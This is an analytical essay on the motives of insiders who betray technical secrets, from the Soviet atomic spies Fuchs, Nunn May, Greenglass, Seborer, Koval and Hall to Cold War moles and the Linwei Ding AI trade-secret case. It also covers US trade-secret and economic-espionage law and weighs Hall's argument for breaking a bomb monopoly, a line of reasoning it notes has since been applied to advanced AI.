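# Why insiders betray technical secrets: from the atomic spies to AI researchers

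## What counts as a motive for betraying technical secrets

Trusted employees have handed over closely guarded technical knowledge over the past century, from the design of the atomic bomb to details of the data centres where Google trains AI models. The usual account of their motives has three stages. In the 1940s, believers in communism gave the bomb to the Soviet Union because they thought it was right. Later in the Cold War, the typical traitor was a paid mole. American media called 1985 the "Year of the Spy" after a series of arrests. *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (Reagan, 2014) lists these arrests, including those of John Walker, whose family ring passed classified material to the Soviet Union, and Ronald Pelton, a former National Security Agency employee who sold military secrets to the Soviet Union. Today, on this account, states recruit experts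 by offering them jobs, laboratories and grants. The two questions here are whether motives changed in that order and which of them might lead someone at an AI company to betray secrets.

An insider is a person whose job gives authorised access to an organisation's secrets. Until 2023, NPSA, the British government's authority on protective security, used the word only for people who exploited their access or meant to. Its definition now covers anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or knowledge, and *Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, uses nearly the same wording. The newer definition is better for studying motives because the old one excluded honest employees, so nobody could sensibly ask why some insiders betray their employers and most do not.

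A volunteer is an insider who offers secrets without being asked, whether for pay or not (intelligence officers also say "walk-in"). A recruit is an insider whom an intelligence service, a friend or a relative approached first. A mole spies on the organisation that employs him, usually for years, and may have started as a volunteer or a recruit. Larry Wu-tai Chin, a former CIA analyst on Reagan's list for 1985, faced charges of having spied for China since 1952.

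The claim that most spies volunteer depends partly on whether people brought in by a friend count as volunteers or recruits. The former CIA officer Heuer, in *The Insider Espionage Threat*, credits insiders with the initiative in about 75% of American cases over two decades, but his figure includes people whom a close friend drew in after volunteering himself. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015*, a study for the US Defense Department, classifies people as recruits if friends or family brought them in.

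### Motive, opportunity, trigger and excuse

A motive here means a reason without which the person would not have acted. Accounts of spy cases often conflate motive with the other conditions for betrayal. Heuer names four preconditions. The insider needs a motive and an opportunity, which means both access to something valuable and a way to reach someone who wants it. He has to overcome his inhibitions (moral values, loyalty to colleagues, fear of being caught). And some event, the trigger, has to prompt him to act. Herbig splits the inhibitions into internal and external constraints, leaves out the trigger and adds "conception", by which she presumably means that the idea has to occur to the person.

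Heuer writes that most people with access to classified information have the opportunity to betray it, and many have a financial or other personal motive. Betrayal is rare, he argues, because their inhibitions usually stop them. A motive can therefore explain why one person betrayed secrets and still be little help in predicting who will.

An insider may also have an excuse, and Heuer gives a typical one: "I'm only getting back what they owe me." The insider may tell himself this beforehand to quiet his conscience, or first say it in front of a judge. Either way, he could sincerely believe it even if it was not the reason he acted.

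To help sort these out, we can use the counterfactual test: would the betrayal still have happened if one motive were removed and everything else stayed the same? Suppose an engineer at a chip company owes $80,000, resents the manager who promoted a colleague over him, and admires a foreign country where he once spent a year. In March the company cancels bonuses. In April he copies a set of design files and offers them to that country's consulate.

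Suppose an employee takes secret technical files to a foreign consulate after his bonus is cancelled. He is in debt, was passed over for promotion and admires the foreign country, so there is evidence for greed, revenge and divided loyalty. Each counts as a motive only if he would not have stolen the files without it. If he would have gone to the consulate even without the debt, the debt was not a motive, however welcome the money. If he would have stayed at his desk had he been promoted, the grievance was a motive. Without his admiration for the country, he might have sold the same files to a rival company. In that case, the admiration explains who got the secrets, but not why he stole them. The cancelled bonus looks like a trigger, since without it he might only have gone later.

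Access to the files also passes the test, because a person can't hand over files he can't reach. The definition therefore includes the word "reason", and the test applies only to what the person wanted or believed.

The test has a well-known weakness. If the debt and the grievance would each have been enough alone, removing them one at a time wrongly rules out both, and they have to be removed together to show that they mattered. It is probably more common that only the two combined could overcome his fear, in which case both were motives and "was it money or resentment?" has no answer. Nobody can rerun a life to apply the test, but it does help identify which evidence would be useful. If a spy turns down payment, that is some evidence against money as a motive. If he carries on for years after clearing his debts, they explain at most how he began.

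### Five acts that people confuse

An AI developer's secrets include model weights, training methods, and chip and data-centre designs. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it. Training methods include the choice of data, the order of the steps and the knowledge of which experiments failed. They are harder to copy in full, but they can help a rival build future models as well as the current one. Chip and data-centre designs matter because they affect how cheaply a company can train models. Some of the chip blueprints at issue in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

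An insider can part with such secrets in at least five ways, and the motives behind them tend to differ.

*Espionage for a state* means passing secrets to a foreign government or its agents. In what Herbig calls the classic form, the secrets are national security information, usually classified. Most of a private AI company's files are unclassified, so American prosecutors would normally have to use the trade-secret laws.

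*Trade-secret theft* means taking a company's secrets for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, such as a competitor, a start-up or the thief.

*Leaking to the public* gives the secret to everyone at once, including foreign governments. Herbig treats leaks as a type of espionage, and the damage may well be comparable. But leakers and spies probably have different motives, because a leaker wants the world to read what he has taken, while what a spy takes usually loses value once others know it is gone.

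*Whistleblowing* is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to people who can act on it. Since 2016, US law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. People disagree about what separates whistleblowing from leaking. Herbig lists Edward Snowden, who gave journalists documents on surveillance by the National Security Agency, as a leaker, while his supporters call him a whistleblower.

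*Changing jobs* with knowledge in one's head is ordinarily lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) cites the Justice Department's view that the criminal law does not reach people who make use of "lawfully developed knowledge, skill, or abilities". The department also holds that memorising a trade secret can count as stealing it, but concedes that such cases are hard to prove without physical evidence of copying. Nobody can memorise a file of model weights, but an AI researcher who has spent two years learning which training methods work will inevitably take that knowledge to a new job, and it is often unclear how much of it is general skill and how much is a trade secret.

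### The two American statutes

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences. Section 1832 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code covers ordinary trade-secret theft. Section 1831 covers economic espionage, and applies to whoever steals a trade secret "intending or knowing that the offense will benefit any foreign government", as the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021) puts it, or a foreign instrumentality or agent. The main differences, as the Congressional Research Service sets them out, are these:

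| | Trade-secret theft (§1832) | Economic espionage (§1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent tied to it |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Economic, reputational, strategic or tactical |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | No such requirement |
| Link to commerce | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | No such requirement |
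| Maximum for an individual | 10 years, $250,000 | 15 years, $5 million |

(Fines can go higher, to twice the gain or loss.)

Under section 1831, the economic espionage law, a foreign company counts as a "foreign instrumentality" only if a government controls or dominates it. The same act can therefore be trade-secret theft without being economic espionage. In August 2026 a federal judge threw out Ding's seven convictions for economic espionage, for lack of evidence that he intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, but let his seven convictions for trade-secret theft stand.

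The commerce requirement once limited protection for software that a company builds only for its own use. In 2012 an appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied trading code from Goldman Sachs, because section 1832 then covered only products that were for sale or on their way to market. Congress rewrote the clause the same year to include products and services "used in" commerce. Without that change, section 1832 might not have covered much of an AI developer's in-house training software.

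Neither section requires proof of motive in the sense defined above. An engineer who sells secrets to a foreign government laboratory purely for the money is guilty of economic espionage as long as he knows who the buyer is. An engineer who takes secrets to a private start-up out of love for his country may be guilty only of trade-secret theft, unless prosecutors can show that he intended its government to benefit or knew that it would. The outcome of a section 1831 case, whether conviction or acquittal, is therefore weak evidence of whether the defendant acted out of national loyalty.

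According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, the government must prove that the thief intended an economic benefit for somebody other than the owner. Someone who stole model weights and published them on principle, wanting nobody to profit, would therefore seem to fall outside section 1832, though perhaps not outside other laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Based on the wording alone, a prosecutor might even try section 1831, arguing that the publisher knew a foreign government would download the file.

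### Why motives are hard to establish

Much of what we know about a spy's motives comes from the spy, usually after his arrest, when he has reasons to shade the story. Conscience sounds better than greed in a memoir, and a sentencing judge may be more sympathetic to debt or family trouble than to belief in a cause. Herbig notes that prosecutors in espionage cases often offer a lighter charge in exchange for information, so a confession can be part of a bargain. Even a spy who confesses honestly may be wrong about his own motives. Heuer thinks that many people who spy for money have emotional needs more pressing than their financial ones, and value the money as a sign of success or power. That is plausible, but it should be used sparingly because it can be applied to any paid spy and is very hard to refute.

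Prosecutors also have to choose a story, and they choose one they can prove. Herbig found that twice as many people had been charged with acting as agents of a foreign government since 2001 as in any earlier decade. She suggests this is because the espionage statutes require stricter proof of the defendant's state of mind. Other defendants plead guilty to charges as minor as mishandling documents, and the court may then never examine their motives.

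It is also hard to establish a motive from what someone did later. At a hearing before the Ding ruling, prosecutors argued that he had planned to work with Chinese state bodies from the time he began copying files. The judge answered that he could hardly infer an intention in April from what Ding did the following September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Historians face the same problem whenever a spy's later life seems to explain why he started spying.

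Finally, researchers can study only the cases they know about. Herbig's 209 Americans are the known cases in open sources, and she says there are undoubtedly more. The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample. Payment leaves traces such as bank records and unexplained cars, while an insider who takes no money and tells nobody gives investigators less to find, so counts of known cases may well overstate how often greed is the motive. The record is probably thinner still for company secrets. The Justice Department suggests that where proof of theft is lacking, a company may do better to sue a former employee than to press for a prosecution, and a lawsuit can end in a settlement that leaves the motive unexplained.

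The most useful evidence of motive is usually what an insider wrote or did before anyone suspected him, such as the terms of his first offer or how he responded when someone tried to give him cash.

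## Communist conviction among the atomic spies

The first stage of the usual account is based on a handful of people who gave the Soviet Union secrets of the wartime atomic bomb project, for motives described as ideological. A spy has an ideological motive if he acts because he holds a doctrine under which the recipient should have the secret. A communist who sells documents to cover his gambling debts has political opinions but not an ideological motive.

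Several beliefs could have led a scientist to help Moscow in the 1940s. A party communist thought the Soviet Union deserved help because it was building the society of the future. An anti-fascist wanted Germany beaten, and from June 1941 the Red Army was doing much of the fighting. Someone who was neither might still have felt that Britain and America owed an ally the truth about a new weapon. The dates of the spying help to distinguish these motives. Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the alliance soon broke down, so neither anti-fascism nor loyalty to an ally easily explains a spy who was still passing documents in 1948.

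The Hitler–Stalin pact, which lasted from 1939 to 1941, also helps distinguish communist loyalty from anti-fascism as a motive. *The Viennese Connection* (Brown, 2009) describes Engelbert Broda, an Austrian communist chemist in London whom MI5, the British security service, was watching. Broda seemed ambivalent about the British war effort while the pact held, then supported the Allies once Germany attacked the Soviet Union. He was also an anti-fascist, but when the two beliefs conflicted he apparently followed the party.

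### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, a German theoretical physicist, came to communism through anti-fascism. As a student in Kiel, he left the Social Democrats in 1932 because they backed other parties in a common front against Hitler. The MacTutor biography *Emil Klaus Julius Fuchs* quotes his argument that "only a united working class could stop [Hitler]". He joined the Communist Party, fled the Nazis in 1933 and settled in Britain. The British interned him as an enemy alien in 1940, then released him. In 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls asked him to help with secret war work in Birmingham.

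Fuchs volunteered to spy. When he learned that the work was for an atomic bomb, he went to a fellow communist, who put him in touch with Soviet intelligence. At first he handed over only papers he had written himself, but later he handed over everything he had. From New York he reported on gaseous diffusion, the process the Americans then adopted for enriching uranium. From Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that built the bomb, he sent the design of the plutonium weapon. He also attended a secret conference there on the hydrogen bomb in April 1946, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). He took small sums for expenses and, once, a few hundred dollars.

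In January 1950 Fuchs dictated a confession to William Skardon of MI5. In an extract in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he says he had meant only to tell the Russians that the work was going on, but agreed to supply details when they wanted them. In a longer passage, read out in court, he explains that he had "complete confidence in Russian policy" and believed that the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to death. That second belief shows distrust of his own side, which is a very different motive from wanting to share a secret with a trusted ally.

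In the best-known part of his confession, Fuchs said he had used his Marxist philosophy to divide his mind into two compartments. In one he could be "free and easy and happy" with his friends, and the other served to stop him if he came close to giving himself away. He called this "controlled schizophrenia". It describes how he lived with spying rather than why he spied, so it belongs with what Heuer calls overcoming inhibitions.

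His account of his doubts is better evidence of motive. After the war he came to disapprove of many Soviet actions, and he began to withhold some information while leading the theoretical physicists at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. He made his last delivery in February or March 1949, then missed one meeting because he was ill and decided not to go to the next. He passed on less as his confidence in Soviet policy fell, as we would expect if that confidence was his motive. Fear of arrest is a weaker explanation, because the American tip that led to him reached London only that autumn. But affection for his Harwell colleagues may also have played a part, and he had reason to stress his doubts when confessing to MI5.

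About a year before his death in 1988, Fuchs told an interviewer that he had never considered himself a spy and that the great powers had to hold a weapon like the atomic bomb in common. In 1950, by contrast, he had called handing over the plutonium design "the worst I have done". The later account may partly reflect four decades of hindsight and his career in East Germany, where he moved on his release in 1959 and became deputy head of a nuclear research institute. Time's *East Germany Return of the Traitor* reported that he had begun to doubt communism while in prison. If so, he moved to East Germany despite his doubts, but he may have had other reasons to go, since his father lived there and Britain had taken away his citizenship.

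Without his communism, Fuchs would probably have kept the secret, as other refugee physicists who hated Hitler did. Anti-fascism made him a communist, but he went on spying for almost four years after Germany's defeat.

### Alan Nunn May

It is less clear whether Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who worked in Montreal on the Anglo-Canadian part of the project, volunteered or was recruited. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, treated him as a recruit whom Soviet officers sought out in Canada because they knew he was a communist and a key scientist. In a statement shortly before his death, reported by Brown, May put the start earlier. In 1942, while working in Cambridge, he had to analyse an American report that Germany was planning radioactive weapons, and he used party contacts to warn the Soviets. After that, he said, they had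 him "booked" as a source, and two years later they came back to him for more information.

May gave his contact tiny samples of two kinds of uranium and a written report on atomic energy. He first claimed that most of the information was about to be published anyway. Near the end of his life, he admitted that he had also borrowed secret reports from the laboratory's library for the Soviets to copy.

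He gave several reasons for what he did. In his 1946 confession, which The Independent quotes, he said the affair had been "extremely painful" and that he had acted for "the safety of mankind". In prison in 1949 he told Skardon that he had merely wished to encourage an ally. According to the Nuclear Museum, he also spoke of securing victory over Germany and Japan and of promoting peaceful atomic energy. On his release in 1952 he told the press, "I myself think that I acted rightly", and he never disavowed communism.

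Sympathy for an ally fits May better than Fuchs as a motive. May's first message was a warning about a German weapon, and in October 1945 he failed to turn up for a meeting with a new Soviet contact in London. But he handed over the uranium after Germany had surrendered. Rebecca West, who wrote about the British traitors, doubted that he spied to promote the free exchange of science. She pointed out that he had advised the Soviets against recruiting another British communist, partly because the man was careless and indiscreet. Her evidence isn't decisive, since a sincere believer in open science might also have wanted to avoid prison.

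Brown describes non-communist colleagues of May's on the British side who also moved atomic knowledge through unofficial channels. John Cockcroft, who ran the Montreal laboratory, let the French physicist Lew Kowarski take his notes home, and told him that a little notebook could hardly count as a written document. So scientists could believe in sharing atomic knowledge without being communists. Going to Soviet military intelligence seems to have been a further step, and May's party membership is probably why he took it.

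### Greenglass, Rosenberg and Seborer

David Greenglass understood the least physics of the known spies at Los Alamos. He was a machinist and army sergeant in his early twenties who had joined the Young Communist League at 16. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he did not realise he was working on an atomic bomb until his wife, Ruth, told him. She had heard it from Soviet operatives who wanted him as a source. Greenglass testified that his sister Ethel and her husband, Julius Rosenberg, helped persuade him. He supplied sketches of moulds for the bomb's explosive lenses, a rough diagram of the bomb itself, and a list of people at Los Alamos who might agree to spy. He took $850 in all, and later $5,000 with instructions to flee.

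Greenglass pleaded guilty and testified against the Rosenbergs, whom a jury convicted of conspiracy in March 1951. Julius, an engineer, had run a spy ring that mostly passed on secrets about military electronics. The Rosenbergs denied everything up to their execution in 1953, so they left no account of their motives. Greenglass's testimony is a poor substitute, because he admitted half a century later that he did not remember his sister Ethel typing his notes, although he had sworn in court that she did.

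The fourth known spy at Los Alamos, after Fuchs, Greenglass and the young American physicist Theodore Hall, was unknown to the public until 2019. In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes (2019) used FBI files to identify him as Oscar Seborer, an army technician trained in electrical engineering. All the Seborer children were drawn to the American Communist Party. The go-between was a family friend, Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for the Soviet trading company Amtorg who had met the eldest brother, Max, at university.

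Nobody outside Russia knows what Seborer passed on. Needleman told a friend, who was secretly an FBI informant, that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But in a 1947 message, the KGB wrote that a group of sources closely matching the family had "hardly been used" for espionage. Klehr and Haynes think he may have given more to Soviet military intelligence before the KGB took over the group. There is no record of what he was paid, if anything, and he never confessed.

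Oscar and his brother Stuart left America in 1951 and eventually settled in Moscow, where they joined the Soviet Communist Party. After Oscar's funeral in 2015, a friend said that both brothers had kept their convictions. Such a long commitment is fairly good evidence of belief, though by then they had little to go back to. It is better evidence than Stuart's claim at an army loyalty hearing in 1949 that he was "vigorously and emphatically opposed" to communism.

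### George Koval, a Soviet officer in American uniform

George Koval was a different type of spy because he was already a Soviet agent when he joined the bomb project. He grew up in Iowa, moved with his family to the Soviet Union in 1932 and studied chemistry in Moscow. Soviet military intelligence trained him and sent him back to the United States in 1940. The US Army then drafted him and, unaware that he was a spy, posted him to the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and later to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that made polonium for the bomb's trigger. He returned to Moscow in 1948.

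Koval was already working for Soviet intelligence when he gained insider access. He may well have been a convinced communist, but even without that conviction he would still have had orders, a career in Moscow, and a wife and parents living under Soviet rule. His case therefore does little to explain why a trusted employee becomes a spy.

### Was communism enough?

Apart from Koval, every spy in these cases had communist ties before he had access to secrets. Some of this pattern comes from the way Soviet intelligence chose its targets, so it is weaker evidence that doctrine was the motive than it first appears. The Joint Committee noted that recruiters approached a few well-placed people rather than ordinary project workers, and that they picked Greenglass because of his communist past. If recruiters approach only communists, all their recruits will be communists, whatever persuaded them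 to agree. This objection doesn't apply to Fuchs, because nobody approached him, or to May's warning in 1942, if he told the truth about it.

Communist belief was also not enough to make someone a spy. The physicist Desmond Bernal was an open communist who did secret war work in Britain, including planning for the D-Day landings. Roger Hollis of MI5 wrote in December 1943 that the service had detected no leak to the party on matters involving Bernal. Many people had this motive but few acted on it, which is also Heuer's point about money.

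### Why Moscow paid people who did not ask for money

Three of the spies took Soviet cash, but this is weak evidence that they spied for money. The sums were small. The largest payment the committee recorded for Fuchs was about a month of his salary at Harwell. The committee said May "was made to take $500" and described the payments as a standard Soviet technique, in which officers pressed token amounts on their agents to corrupt them further, to be able to blackmail them and to make them show subservience.

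The blackmail explanation seems overstated, because an officer who held May's report and uranium samples could already have ruined him, and a receipt added little. Taking money could, however, undermine a believer's claim to have acted purely from conviction. In 1947 the Association of Scientific Workers, to which May belonged, was still asking for a shorter sentence, and the Otago Daily Times' *Plea for Leniency* (1947) reported that the association had to "completely repudiate the suggestion" that he had acted for gain.

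Greenglass is the exception, because the committee thought money "may have been a distinct factor" in his case. It wrote that he took money willingly, starting with $150 the first time he handed anything over. But his wife had recruited him by appealing to his politics, so the money seems more likely to have kept him spying than to have started him.

### Family and personality

It is hard to say how much communist belief contributed to Greenglass's spying. He would not have known what he was building or had any way to reach a Soviet officer without Ruth and Julius, and Julius would never have asked him to spy if not for communism. Both family and communism were therefore necessary, but family ties gave him the opportunity as well as a motive. In Seborer's case, the influence of family and communism is almost impossible to separate, because he learned his politics at home and met his handler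 through his brother.

Fuchs's father, a Lutheran pastor who later became a Quaker, also influenced him by teaching his children to follow their consciences even when he disagreed with them. He was a pacifist who disapproved of much that went on in communist Eastern Europe, and he did not share his son's politics. His teaching might explain why Fuchs found it easy to break rules that others obeyed, but not why he broke them for the Soviet Union.

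The Joint Committee also suspected ego. It described Fuchs and May as bachelors with few friends, and imagined that they enjoyed knowing their seemingly dull lives affected the destiny of nations. The committee was guessing, and some of its own evidence conflicts with this description. Hans Bethe, Fuchs's superior at Los Alamos, recalled that Fuchs visited colleagues at home about twice a week and that everybody liked him. West found "extreme egotism and vanity" in Fuchs's confession, and she may have been right. But many gifted people are vain and very few of them become spies, so vanity alone is a weak explanation.

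Loneliness may have helped keep Fuchs spying. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes his controller in England, Ursula Beurton, on "how precious these meetings with another German comrade were". She was describing her own isolation as much as his, but Fuchs hid his politics from all his friends and presumably valued half an hour with someone who shared them. He had sought a Soviet contact before he had any such meetings, so companionship better explains why he continued spying than why he started.

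### Why the supply of believers shrank

The Soviet networks began to collapse within weeks of the war's end. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with about a hundred secret documents, which exposed May. That autumn Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had been spying for the Soviets, went to the FBI. The KGB recalled officers she could name and shut down many of its American networks, as Klehr and Haynes recount.

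When Moscow tried to revive its contacts in 1947, it found that several of its atomic sources had left the project. The war was over, and they had gone back to university or into business, though they had not lost their faith in communism. Seborer applied for a civilian post at Los Alamos that May but withdrew the application a month later.

Venona was the American codename for Soviet intelligence messages from 1940 to 1948 that codebreakers gradually deciphered. The decrypts led to Fuchs, whose arrest in February 1950 led to his courier, Harry Gold. Gold led the FBI to Greenglass, and by July Julius Rosenberg was in custody. Because the governments kept Venona secret, prosecutors needed other evidence. Fuchs's conviction rested entirely on his confession, according to the catalogue of MI5's files at The National Archives. The decrypts became public only in 1995. They are valuable because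 Soviet officers wrote them at the time for their superiors, not to persuade a court, but they identify sources better than they explain the sources' motives.

Screening also became much stricter. During the war the Americans had accepted British assurances that Fuchs and May were loyal, without making their own inquiries. From 1947 the FBI investigated everyone on the atomic project, and other agencies ran loyalty reviews. The reviews were crude. Oscar Seborer's superiors at a navy laboratory tried to remove him in 1949 because of his communist associations. After a transfer he was the only man in his unit without a clearance, and he resigned in 1951. Nobody suspected him of espionage at the time, and the FBI learned of it only in the mid-1950s.

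Reaching Moscow through the party became dangerous. Fuchs had simply asked a fellow communist for an introduction. In the United States, the party had lost its regular link with the Soviets under legal pressure. Morris and Jack Childs, the brothers who rebuilt the link in the 1950s, were both FBI informants, and Needleman gave the Seborers away by talking to Jack.

In 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in a secret speech that soon leaked, and later that year Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary. Many Western communists left their parties. By then, defections, demobilisation and screening had already broken up the atomic networks by reducing the opportunity to spy, so the events of 1956 cannot explain the networks' end, though they are often given as the reason the ideological spy disappeared. They did reduce motive among people who might have volunteered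 later, but no one knows how many such people there were. Even the wartime spies were hard to count. In 1951 the Joint Committee named three insiders who had definitely passed atomic secrets to the Soviets, and Hall, Seborer and Koval were not among them.

### Belief after the Cold War: Montes and Myers

Ana Montes spied for Cuba from 1985 until her arrest in September 2001, and rose to become the Defense Intelligence Agency's senior analyst on Cuba. Cuban intelligence recruited her before she joined the agency, through a fellow graduate student who knew how angry she was about American policy in Central America. Among other secrets, she gave Cuba the identities of American intelligence officers working undercover. She took money for expenses but no salary. At her sentencing in 2002 she told the judge, "I obeyed my conscience rather than the law", and argued that Cuba had a right to defend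 itself against an unfair American policy.

Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife, Gwendolyn, worked for Cuba for about 30 years. He visited Cuba in 1978 and praised its revolution in his diary. A Cuban official recruited the couple the next year and encouraged him to look for a government job with access to secrets. They too received little beyond their expenses. Before a judge sentenced him to life in prison in 2010, Myers said that they had wanted to help the Cuban people defend their revolution and had not acted out of anger at America.

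Both cases meet the definition of an ideological motive, although the doctrines differ. Myers believed in a revolution, much as Fuchs had. Montes spoke mainly of justice between a large country and a small one, an argument that someone with no interest in communism could have made. Neither is known to have belonged to a communist party, so the screening that pushed Oscar Seborer out of his job would probably have missed them.

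## Giving away the bomb to prevent a monopoly

Some people who worked on the atomic bomb feared what any country might do if it alone had one. They thought such a country could dictate to the rest, and that a rival with its own bomb would restrain it. An insider who leaks because of this belief has an anti-monopoly motive. He need not admire the country that gets the secret, the way Fuchs admired the Soviet Union, but he must think it strong enough to act as a counterweight. One way to tell this motive from admiration is to imagine the countries swapped. Someone who only wanted to prevent a monopoly would have sent Soviet secrets to Washington if Moscow had been ahead.

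### Theodore Hall

Theodore Hall gave this reason more clearly than any other spy. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, hired him from Harvard when he was 18. He arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944 as its youngest scientist and soon led a team testing implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives.

In October 1944 Hall went home on leave for his nineteenth birthday. He and Saville Sax, his Harvard roommate, went looking for a Soviet agent and found Sergei Kurnakov, a journalist who worked for Soviet intelligence. Hall gave him a report on Los Alamos and the names of its leading scientists, and Sax took a copy to the Soviet consulate. *Yellow Notebook No.1*, which contains notes Vassiliev took from KGB files in the 1990s, summarises the cable that reported this to Moscow. The summary mentions no request for money. The CIA's *Selected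 Venona Messages* lists a cable from the next day as "Theodore Hall recruited", but Hall was a volunteer, since he and Sax made the first approach.

The Soviets suspected an FBI trap until they saw how good the material was. Late in 1944 Hall gave Sax a written description of implosion. Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, the journalists who told Hall's story in *Bombshell* (1997), concluded that he had revealed the principle before Fuchs did, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*. Hall later worked through another courier, Lona Cohen, and wrote at least one report on a newspaper, using milk as invisible ink. His Soviet handlers complained that they could not read several words. By May 1945 he had also supplied a list of eight project sites and a short account of four ways to separate the uranium needed for a bomb.

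Hall moved to the University of Chicago in 1946 and switched to biophysics. He kept some contact with the Soviets after the war but had ended it by 1950 because he increasingly disliked military uses of nuclear physics, according to a Guardian obituary reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*.

### Why prosecutors never charged him

By 1950 the Venona codebreakers had identified Hall, and in March 1951 the FBI questioned him and Sax separately for three hours. Both denied everything. The usual explanation for why Hall was not prosecuted is that the FBI had no evidence it could use in court without exposing Venona. In *Why spy?*, the historian Wellerstein (2015) adds that Hall had used a different courier from Fuchs and Greenglass, so their courier, Harry Gold, could not testify against him.

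In The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*, the journalist Dave Lindorff proposed another explanation for why the FBI dropped its case against Theodore Hall. Hall's older brother, Edward, was an Air Force officer who designed rocket engines for nuclear missiles. Arresting Theodore would have made it very hard to keep Edward in his job. The FBI interviewed Edward in June 1951, and the Air Force promoted him within weeks. Lindorff sees the promotion as a signal to the FBI to drop the case, which it effectively did the following February. He also points out that the Soviets already knew about Venona from their own spies, and that prosecutors had won the Rosenberg case without introducing it at trial.

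The importance of Hall's brother may well explain why the FBI did not press harder, but the evidence is circumstantial. The lack of a trial seems sufficiently explained by the fact that nobody was willing to testify against Hall as Greenglass had against the Rosenbergs. Hall had told another Harvard friend at Los Alamos, the physicist Roy Glauber, about meeting a Soviet agent, but Glauber denied knowing anything when the FBI asked him in 1966.

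Hall moved to Cambridge, England, in 1962. He turned down an invitation from British intelligence to confess, and the public heard of him only after the release of the Venona decrypts in the mid-1990s.

### What he said in the 1990s and in 1944

By then Hall was ill, and he began to explain himself. In written statements for *Bombshell*, he admitted no specific act of espionage, but said that in 1944 he had worried that an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous if a depression followed the war. He had seen the last depression help fascists take power in Europe and feared the same could happen in the United States. He was more direct in an interview for CNN's series on the Cold War: "The right thing to do was to act to break the American monopoly."

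Wellerstein is suspicious of this account because it was much easier to talk about the balance of power in 1997 than in 1944. He places Hall's motives somewhere between ideology and ego. His suspicion is reasonable, but there is also a record from the time. In November 1944, Kurnakov reported to his superiors that he had asked Hall why he was giving away American secrets, and that Hall had answered that only the Soviet Union "could be entrusted with such a terrible thing". Hall added that since nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, the Soviets should know about it so that they would not come to a peace conference as "a blackmailed power".

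So Hall did not invent the fear of a monopoly in old age. But in Kurnakov's report, the young Hall thought only the Soviet Union could be trusted with the bomb, so a Soviet monopoly would presumably not have troubled him. Kurnakov may have exaggerated, since he had reason to make a new source sound devoted. Even so, Hall had belonged to the Young Communist League, according to the KGB cable, and in a 1997 memorandum he recalled believing that the Soviet economic system had achieved great successes. This is hard to reconcile with a radio interview in which he said he had had no interest in helping the Soviet Union.

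Hall probably needed both beliefs to act as he did. Fear of a monopoly was his only urgent reason to act, but if he had not also trusted the Soviet Union, he would probably have looked for another way to prevent one.

### The argument and its weak points

Hall's statements imply an argument with five premises, and people have since applied much the same reasoning to advanced AI:

1. It is dangerous for one country to have a monopoly on the bomb.
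2. The world would be safer if a second country had it too.
3. A leak would bring that about sooner.
4. The country that receives the secret is fit to hold the weapon.
5. One person may make this decision alone.

The leak is justified only if all five claims are true. Someone who is 80% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% sure that all five are true.

The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In that time the depression Hall feared did not return, no fascist government came to power, and the Americans did not drop another bomb. Hall's defenders reply that the monopoly might have become more dangerous had it lasted. Lindorff cites declassified plans for a pre-emptive attack on the Soviet Union with the hundreds of weapons the United States would have had by 1951. Military staffs plan for many wars that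 their governments never start, so the plans are fairly weak evidence that the United States intended to attack.

Hall has a better reply, that he was guarding against an unlikely disaster. In the 1997 memorandum he said the danger "probably wouldn't happen anyhow" and that he wanted to make it even less likely. A small chance of disaster can justify a precaution, but by the same reasoning he should have considered the small chances of disaster that came with arming Stalin.

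According to ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024), Lindorff credits Hall and Fuchs with bringing about mutual deterrence, in which neither side dares to attack because the other would destroy it in return. But a second holder also makes an arms race possible, and Lindorff concedes that the standoff led to a costly one instead of the ban on nuclear weapons that Hall expected. His answer is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. That matters, but it is only one case. We would expect several decades without a nuclear war if deterrence is reliable, but we might also see them if it is unreliable and we have been lucky.

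*The effect of the leak.* Albright and Kunstel estimate that Hall and Fuchs together brought the Soviet bomb forward by two to five years. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to measure, because Soviet scientists redid all the work themselves and most of the effort in building a bomb goes into making the uranium or plutonium. Hall's own share is even less certain, since Fuchs was sending the same design. But Hall knew nothing about Fuchs, and having a second source gave a suspicious intelligence service more reason to believe the first.

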